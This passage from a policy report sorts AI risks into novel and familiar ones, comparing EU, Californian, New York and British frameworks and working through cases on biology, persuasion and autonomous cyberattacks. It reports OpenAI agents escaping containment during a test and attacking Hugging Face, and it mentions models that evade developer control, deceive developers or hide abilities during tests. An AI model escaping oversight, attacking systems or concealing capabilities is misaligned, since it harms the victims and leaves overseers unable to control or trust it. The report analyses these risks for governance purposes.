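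- The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not reach a product outside the high-risk categories, even if it contains a systemic-risk model. Within those categories, the maker of the product has to reduce only the risks that it can reasonably remove through design or technical information. It usually cannot redesign somebody else's model.
- Data protection law applies to some models and not to others, and regulators decide case by case.
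- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers a short list of dominant companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

CDT shows convincingly that these laws often don't cover the company that makes the model. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim against the employer, but the employer may have no way of finding or fixing bias in a system it bought. The high-risk duties that the drafters relied on will not start until December 2027.

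The last reason was the narrow reading of Article 3(65). Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors report that the act's lead negotiators wrote to the Commission to reject this reading, and that Recital 110 comes almost entirely from an international code of conduct that mentions harmful bias. CDT added that discrimination can qualify even on the narrow reading. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who used it. The finding suggests that one kind of bias grows with capability, but it does not show that the bias is specific to frontier models, because the smaller models were prejudiced too.

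These critics are not independent of one another. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which also signed the 5Rights letter, and Caroli helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser. A separate criticism came from Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which objected to the compulsory list and called for companies to focus on "risks that present more immediate concerns".

The final code of 10 July 2025 was a partial retreat. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer first lists the risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent. It then analyses their characteristics and decides which risks are systemic. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the wording of Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the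 EU market and can spread at scale. Six others, which contribute but are not essential, include risk that grows with the model's capabilities or reach, harm that outpaces the defences, harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and disproportionate harm from a few people or events.

A developer must therefore consider discrimination, but may stop there if it decides that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts who led the drafting would apparently accept that result. In a statement published with the code, they asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

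The four compulsory risks are exempt from this analysis, so they stay on the list even after weaker models catch up. They only partly match Frazier's breaches. The code covers help with weapons that significantly lowers barriers to entry or increases the possible impact, so its test is one of access and degree. It also covers harmful manipulation of large populations, which is close to the misinformation that Frazier would leave to existing law and to the persuasion risk that OpenAI removed from its list.

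### American laws that sort by size

California's SB 53 uses numbers where the EU uses adjectives. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

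- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's AI safety law counts later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 operations that bring a model under it. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet these conditions.

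If SB 53's two thresholds are treated as equivalent, one person killed or seriously injured counts the same as $20 million of property damage. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at somewhat less, about $13 million, and SB 53 counts serious injuries the same as deaths. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, which would have halved the figure to $10 million.

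A few invented cases show how the definition works. In each, the developer could foresee the event, and any loss not mentioned is below the threshold.

| Event | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| An unsupervised model attacks a hospital network and 50 patients die | No, because the law requires more than 50 |
| The same attack kills 51 | Yes |
| An unsupervised model steals $1.1 billion from a bank in one night | Yes, because theft is on the list |
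| Criminals direct a model that helps them steal $5 billion from half a million people | No, because people are directing the thefts |
| A chatbot contributes to 500 suicides in a year | No, because these are separate incidents and encouraging suicide is not on the list |
| Faked videos change the result of an election | No, because nobody dies and no property is lost |

Only the first of these harms is too small to meet the definition. The suicides and the $5 billion fraud are well above the numerical thresholds, but they fail the other conditions. Much of this exclusion depends on the phrase "a single incident", which the law does not define. If an unsupervised model robbed 100,000 people in a weekend, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 100,000. The developer's safety plan need not address harms that fall outside the definition, but their exclusion does not make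 them legal.

The attack on Hugging Face falls close to the line. The agents' unsupervised intrusion matches the list, but no deaths or billion-dollar losses followed. California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident within 15 days, and three of them involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Whether the attack had to be reported would therefore depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

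SB 53 also contains a test of marginal risk. It excludes danger from information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". That wording keeps rival models out of the baseline, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the line at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a narrower standard than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January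 2027, instead uses California's figures for casualties, damage, computing power and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to these laws but adds a yearly third-party audit.

A computing threshold is a poor measure of danger when developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. According to its makers, DeepSeek's R1 fell below even the EU's lower threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model on other evidence, such as its number of users. California has no equivalent power, but its legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

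### Britain's register of emergencies

The British government's National Risk Register covers 89 risks, from pandemics and floods to terrorist attacks and failures of the electricity grid. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. They score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood score reflects the chance of the scenario happening within two years for a deliberate attack, or five years for an accident or natural hazard. The impact score combines several kinds of harm.

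| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

This method scores new and familiar dangers the same way. An attack with an engineered pathogen and an ordinary chemical accident go on the same chart, and either can rank higher. The method also has no sharp cutoff at 50 deaths, because a slightly smaller disaster gets the same score or one point less.

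However, the scale stops at 5, so an accident that kills 1,500 people gets the same score for deaths as a pandemic that kills 150,000. If the two are equally likely, the chart puts them in the same box even though the pandemic's expected loss is a hundred times greater. The register also discards highly unlikely variations, which excludes more of the extreme cases, where most of the expected loss may lie. This is reasonable for the register's main purpose, emergency planning, because hospitals and councils need a definite scenario to prepare for. But it makes the register a poor guide to how much a government should spend on preventing the worst cases.

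The register also leaves out harms that don't happen as a single event. Fraudsters stole about £1.17 billion from customers of British banks in 2024, according to the industry's trade body. A single disaster that caused the same loss would score 4 for economic cost, and a similar loss is almost certain next year. But the loss is spread over millions of small thefts, so there is no reasonable worst case to describe.

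Since July 2025 the government has published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis for dangers that weaken a country over years. It covers 26 of them, including risks from AI, and describes how each might develop and how it could make sudden emergencies more likely or harder to handle. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. Unlike the register of sudden risks, which ranks its entries, the analysis gives no scores for likelihood and impact, so ministers cannot use it to judge whether a slow erosion of trust deserves more money than a flood defence.

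### What the EPA found when it ranked its own work

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a fuller comparison in the 1980s. About 75 of its managers and specialists spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems and published the results in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and damage to property and other things people value. They did not merge the four rankings, because that would have required deciding how much weight to give cancer cases relative to, for example, damage to lakes.

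The group then compared its rankings with the EPA's effort and with opinion polls. The agency's priorities matched public concern more closely than they matched the experts' estimates of risk. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, ranked high for risk but received little effort, as did global warming. Hazardous waste sites ranked lower but received a great deal of effort. Congress had written many of these priorities into law after public alarm about toxic dumps, so the agency could not shift its spending on its own.

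The public was not necessarily wrong. The experts ranked the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. If the EPA had cut that spending, the risk might have returned. The group also left out how easily each risk could be reduced and what that would cost, both of which the budget model requires. It ignored qualities that people reasonably care about, such as whether a company imposed the risk on its neighbours without asking them. For many of the problems, the experts had so little data that they relied largely on professional judgement.

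Both sides of the AI dispute could use the result. Frazier could say that legislators pass laws on deepfakes before pathogens because voters have heard of deepfakes. His opponents could reply that the alarm over Coxon's resignation post is also public concern and doesn't measure expected loss. Nobody can tell which argument is better without a list like the EPA's for AI, showing the staff and money each risk receives.

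### Which tests each method applies

Of these methods, the EPA's use of remaining risk comes closest to a built-in test for a legal gap. The EU code's drafters discussed legal gaps only to justify what they had left off the list. California's definition includes no such test, although many of the acts it covers, such as murder and theft, are already crimes.

| Method | Novelty | Severity | Speed | Reversibility | Legal gap |
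|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and final code | Required: "specific to" high-impact capabilities | Required, with no figure | Contributes | Contributes | Not in the definition |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Partly: frontier models only, and public information does not count | More than 50 people or $1 billion | A single incident | No | No |
| National Risk Register | No | Scored from 1 to 5 | Sudden events only | Not a separate test | No |
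| Chronic Risks Analysis | No | Described without a score | Slow harms only | Not a separate test | No |
| EPA comparison | No | Ranked by experts | No | Not a separate test | Partly: risk left after existing controls |

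## A procedure for sorting a risk, with three cases

None of these methods covers every step from describing a risk to making a decision that someone must later revisit. A government could combine parts of them into a procedure that does. One version has seven steps, and officials could reasonably choose different cut-offs.

1. Name the actor, the means and the victim. Nobody can test whether "AI makes biology more dangerous", but researchers can test whether a chatbot helps people without laboratory training to make a virus.
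2. Fix a baseline year and keep it. The obvious choice is 2021, the example in OpenAI's definition of net new, because it predates ChatGPT.
3. Measure what AI adds, ideally by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the baseline tools.
4. Judge how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Look for a legal gap.
6. Class the risk as novel or familiar, or put it on a watch list.
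7. Set a review date, and write down in advance what evidence would change the classification.

The measurement follows the marginal-risk method of Kapoor and colleagues. The tests of severity, reversibility and legal gaps draw on OpenAI's criteria, the EU's code and the EPA's comparison.

A risk is novel if AI adds a lot to what people could do in the baseline year and the harm would be severe and hard to undo. It is familiar if officials have good evidence that one of these conditions fails. It goes on the watch list if they know that one condition holds but not whether the other does, for example when the harm would plainly be severe and hard to undo but nobody has measured AI's contribution. The legal gap doesn't affect the classification, but it helps determine whether the government needs a new statute or more investigators, testing and money.

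The classification determines the kind of work a risk calls for. The risk's share of the budget depends instead on expected loss and tractability. Against a novel threat, a government tests models, controls access and builds defences before anyone is hurt, whereas its response to a familiar harm is mostly to enforce the law and help victims, which may well cost more.

The watch list borrows from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that don't meet the framework's five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study how each ability could cause harm, develop tests for it and publish summaries where feasible. It also names possible responses in advance, such as assuming the highest plausible score if a model can hide its abilities during a test.

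But OpenAI reviews this list only "periodically". One entry, long-range autonomy, includes the ability to carry out a cyberattack without a person directing it. It had been on the list for 15 months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had picked the right danger to watch, and checking its unreleased models on a fixed schedule might have shown how close the danger was.

### What a wrong answer costs

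A government that treats a familiar harm as novel pays for controls it doesn't need, burdens useful products and takes staff away from people already being injured. If it treats a novel threat as familiar, it waits for complaints and prosecutions while the danger grows, and may introduce safeguards years late.

To weigh these errors, suppose for illustration that a false alarm costs $1 billion and a missed threat costs $20 billion. Putting the risk on the watch list costs $50 million for tests, plus $5 billion if the threat is real, because the government responds late. If *q* is the chance that the threat is real, the expected cost is $20 billion × *q* for treating the risk as familiar, $1 billion × (1 − *q*) for treating it as novel, and $50 million + $5 billion × *q* for watching it.

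| Chance that the threat is real | Treat as familiar | Watch list | Treat as novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $55 million | $999 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $100 million | $990 million |
| 10% | $2 billion | $550 million | $900 million |
| 30% | $6 billion | $1.55 billion | $700 million |

The watch list is the cheapest option when the chance is between about 0.3 and 16 per cent. Without a watch list, the government should treat the risk as novel if the chance is above about 5 per cent. The watch list therefore lets officials demand better evidence before they impose controls, provided they use the time to collect it.

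### Who should decide

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. All of them work for or govern the company whose products they are judging, and a developer escapes duties if fewer threats are classed as novel. Government bodies have interests too, since a security agency may gain staff if officials class more threats as novel.

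Scientists whose budget doesn't depend on the answer should measure the risk. A minister or another official who answers to the legislature should classify it, because classification depends on value judgements as well as measurements. No laboratory can determine how harmful a false alarm would be if it led to limits on political speech. The official should publish the reasons, summarising any secret evidence, so that critics can see which step they disagree with.

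### Biological help for people without training

The actor in this case is someone with little or no laboratory experience who wants to make a known, dangerous virus. The means is a general-purpose chatbot, and the victims could be anyone the virus infects.

The best measurement comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for the 2021 baseline. Neither group received any laboratory instruction beyond safety training.

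Participants attempted five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the chatbots slightly. The chatbot group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots may have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

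So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the increase only about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent with the internet and 40.4 per cent with chatbots. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had. Counting intermediate steps would require fewer participants, because many more people reach them.

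The trial is also weak evidence about skilled users of AI. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would make the real task harder with or without AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate and want policy to change as new trials come in.

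Developers reach a more alarming answer partly because they reverse the burden of proof. OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 on similar grounds, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology that August. People in the trial used both models, although GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. A company can therefore reasonably treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out, even though novices who used the model in the trial did not do better in the laboratory by a statistically clear margin.

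OpenAI restated this cautious rule in May 2026, when its models were considerably stronger. A precautionary label on a newer model is a reason to run another trial, but it doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice. No trial of comparable size seems to have tested 2026 models, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much current models help.

The harm would be severe and irreversible. Existing law covers weapons and dangerous laboratories but gives officials limited control over a model's advice, so the legal gap is partial. Under the general rule, the risk belongs on the watch list because it is clearly severe but it is unclear how much AI contributes to it.

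The cost of a miss is a reason to go further. Suppose the threat is real and there is a 4.5 per cent chance that someone causes a pandemic costing $4.4 trillion before the government corrects its mistake. A miss then costs about $200 billion instead of the $20 billion in the earlier example. If late action still costs a quarter of that and the other figures stay the same, the government should treat the risk as novel once *q* passes about 2 per cent. It is hard to be 98 per cent sure that no 2026 model gives novices substantial help, so it seems right to classify the risk as novel provisionally.

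Officials should review it when researchers finish a large enough trial of a current model, or after a year at the latest. The risk could return to the watch list if even the upper end of the trial's range showed novices succeeding less than 1.5 times as often with AI as without it.

### Persuasion

Here the actor is a political campaign or a foreign government, the means is a chatbot that argues by text, and the victims are the voters it misleads or manipulates.

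*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026 preprint) gives an unusually good measure of what AI adds. It reports four experiments on 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral subject.

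| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters had good reasons to try hard. They chose the issues, had paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

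The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

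In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Skilled persuaders existed in 2021, so AI has mainly increased the supply of skilled persuasion. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would take human persuaders about 233,000 hours. At £30 an hour, the debaters' basic pay, that would cost £7 million, and few campaigns could find enough such people. Measured by cost and scale, AI adds a lot, but it cannot make a million voters sit through such a conversation. The experiments' participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns would find these conditions hard to reproduce.

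The effects also fade. When the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign that reached a tenth of voters once would therefore raise average agreement across the electorate by about 1.3 points at first, falling to 0.2 some months later. Agreement with a policy isn't a vote, but a campaign just before polling day might still decide a close election, which a country cannot easily rerun. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

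Law offers little help. Fraud statutes cover lies told for money, but political persuasion is mostly legal even when it misleads. The EU bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, but the ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that simply makes more claims than a person can check. American courts have blocked broad laws on election deepfakes, so legislators there may be unable to fill the gap.

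OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 without moving it to its research list, where it put nuclear weapons. It relied on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, on investigations of influence operations, and on support for standards and state laws that help people trace the origin of AI content. OpenAI made this decision before these experiments, and its high threshold for severe harm helps explain it. But it had not said what result would make it reconsider.

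Legal duties brought part of the subject back in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, which covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to them "exploratory" and gives no capability tiers like those for cyberattacks and weapons. It prefers monitoring use after release to testing models beforehand. This makes some sense because the harm depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches, but a developer cannot monitor an open model that someone runs on a private computer.

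In October, OpenAI also made human agency one of five core values for its models' behaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the new guidelines.

Persuasion belongs on the watch list for the opposite reason to biology. Researchers have measured what AI adds, but not how much harm results. A false alarm would also be unusually harmful because it could restrict lawful speech. If that harm were valued at $5 billion instead of the $1 billion in the first example, officials should wait until *q* reached about 50 per cent before treating the risk as novel. They should review the classification at least six months before each national election. Evidence that repeated conversations produce lasting changes, or that chatbots change votes outside paid experiments, would be a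 reason to reclassify persuasion.

### Cyberattacks that no person directs

Criminals already use AI to help break into computers. The newer danger is an AI system that plans and carries out an attack itself, either because someone gave it a general goal or because it went beyond its instructions. The victims are the owners of the attacked network and anyone who depends on it.

The British government has tested this ability on simulated company networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these tests so far. Two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended network in every completed run, without human help or any weakness planted by the testers. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

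The median run also became cheaper and faster, going from $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to $168 and 15.4 hours with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A skilled team could presumably have broken into such a network in 2021, but AI has made the team unnecessary, at least in a simulation, and reduced the cost to a few hundred dollars.

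The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. No human defenders were watching, one important protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than the institute had intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones and did not use cloud services. The institute tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

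Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He also warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

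A large attack could do severe damage, for example by disabling hospitals or power grids. Owners can often restore systems from backups, but they cannot make stolen information secret again. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Those attacks are weaker evidence about autonomous systems than the intrusion at Hugging Face, because people may have directed them.

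Criminal law covers a hacker who uses AI, but it leaves a gap when an AI system attacks someone on its own initiative. Statutes on unauthorised access generally require that a person intended the access, and in such a case perhaps nobody did. The victim could still sue the developer. Haigh thinks that suitable defensive tools and standards already exist, but that organisations now need to adopt them more urgently. Governments may therefore need to add a fairly narrow rule on responsibility for autonomous systems and give defenders a lot of help.

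Both AI's contribution to this risk and the risk's possible severity are well enough established to class it as novel, but it is harder to say when it became novel.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Classification it supports |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network | Watch list |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test | Novel |
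| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Novel |
| 1 December | The institute publishes its results from the well-defended network | Novel, on firmer evidence |

The July incident is the best answer, because AI agents attacked a real company without any person telling them to. Poor containment clearly contributed, and The Korea Times named it as the cause. OpenAI itself concluded that developers should not rely on sealed environments alone. But a containment failure becomes this dangerous only when the system inside can attack others once it gets out.

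The ability itself may have appeared earlier. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, and the British institute spent five months building a test that a model solved the first time anyone used it. The published runs show only that the ability to defeat that network appeared between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

No regulator's trigger would clearly have caught the change before the attack. Computing thresholds determine which developers have duties, but they don't show when a model becomes dangerous. California's definition of catastrophe requires much greater damage than anyone has reported from the intrusion, and its reporting rule applies only after an incident. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's code required developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but the European Commission could not impose fines until August.

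These laws also only partly cover unreleased models. OpenAI applies the process it designed for these laws to its released models, but to internal use only where a model might get around oversight. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The American government's June restrictions applied only to two Anthropic models, so they did not cover OpenAI's experiments.

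A better trigger would apply before a developer gives a capable model tools or a connection to the internet. OpenAI has since adopted something close to this. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A regulator could require such reviews and ask for reports of every escape, whether or not it caused damage.

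Treating the risk as novel has drawbacks too. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run while it improved its safeguards, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Strict limits on access could also hurt defenders. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and the browser's maker has begun to fix them. OpenAI has released that model only to vetted customers, which seems a sensible compromise as long as the vetting works and the people who maintain important software can get access.

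The time available depends on how soon anyone can download an equally capable model. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, an open model with the abilities OpenAI reported in Astra on 1 September could appear between January and April 2027. Vetting customers would then do little to limit access, so the first review should take place by January. Officials should also request a test of the models against human defenders by then. If ordinary security teams reliably stopped the models, the risk could return to the watch list.

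## Sharing the work between institutions

Governments might not need to rank the two kinds of risk if different bodies handle them. One body could test frontier models while another prosecutes employers for biased hiring, each with its own staff and budget. In the United States, politicians have proposed dividing the work between the federal government and the states, and among federal agencies.

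### Washington for development, the states for use

On 22 November 2026, American governors proposed dividing the work of AI governance between levels of government. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) attributes the principles to a council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Sloan's *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026) reports that Moore started the council because he thought the states had to fill a void left by the White House and Congress.

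Under the governors' plan, the federal government would handle national and international risks from AI development, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and safeguards that match "credible, evidence-based risks".

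This division roughly matches the one between novel threats and familiar harms. Dangerous capabilities appear while a company is developing a model, and most familiar harms happen when somebody uses the finished product. The match is imperfect because bias can enter a model during training, and a novel threat can arise during use, such as when a novice asks a chatbot about a virus.

State politicians are also proposing rules for catastrophic risks, which this division of work would leave to Washington. Four days before the governors published their principles, Gavin Newsom presented an 85-page plan for California that covers AI systems that improve themselves, a "kill switch" for models that escape control, and checks on the firms that audit developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that he offered it as a template for federal rules. Doug Fiefia,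 a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to Washington and keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states. Yet *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce a state bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He says states have stepped in because Congress has not acted. If Washington took sole responsibility for catastrophic risks and then passed nothing, neither level of government would regulate them.

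### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the federal bill closest to the governors' division. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tier below.

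| Developer | Revenue and spending on AI development over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

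The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the detailed rules. This official could raise the act's computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the act to cover them.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy.

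On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet public.

If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, the July version would override both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, whereas a floor would override only California's. Harder cases would arise when a state law was stricter in one respect and weaker in another. If a state required reports within 24 hours but set very low fines, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

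### How a law about catastrophe can weaken other protections

A federal law focused on catastrophe can weaken protection against familiar harms if it preempts more state law than it replaces. The four main proposals differ greatly in how much state law they would preempt without replacing.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Likely effect on familiar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | A large loss of protection |
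| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Some loss |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties in the three areas of catastrophic risk | Little loss, if courts respect the exceptions |
| November revision | Less protective laws in those areas | Less still |

The June draft shows how the loss could happen. It dealt mainly with model safety and the workforce. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-made content. California could still have punished someone for publishing a deepfake, but it would have lost a rule that makes deepfakes easier to detect.

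Courts could widen the loss because development and use are hard to separate. If a state requires a chatbot to respond safely to suicidal users, the company may have to change the model itself, and it could argue that the state is regulating development. In June, 203 state lawmakers opposed the draft's three-year freeze because they expected technology companies to "weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's exceptions for minors and for rules on use address much of this worry, but a company could still test their limits in court.

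The July version could also temporarily reduce protection against catastrophe, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their plans and arrange audits. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement in Capitol Releases.

However, the federal government can try to preempt state AI laws without a bill on catastrophic risk. The executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that the state replaced the law before any court ruled. Like the administration's objection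 to work on bias, this pressure probably had little to do with concern about catastrophe.

### Industry's case for one rule

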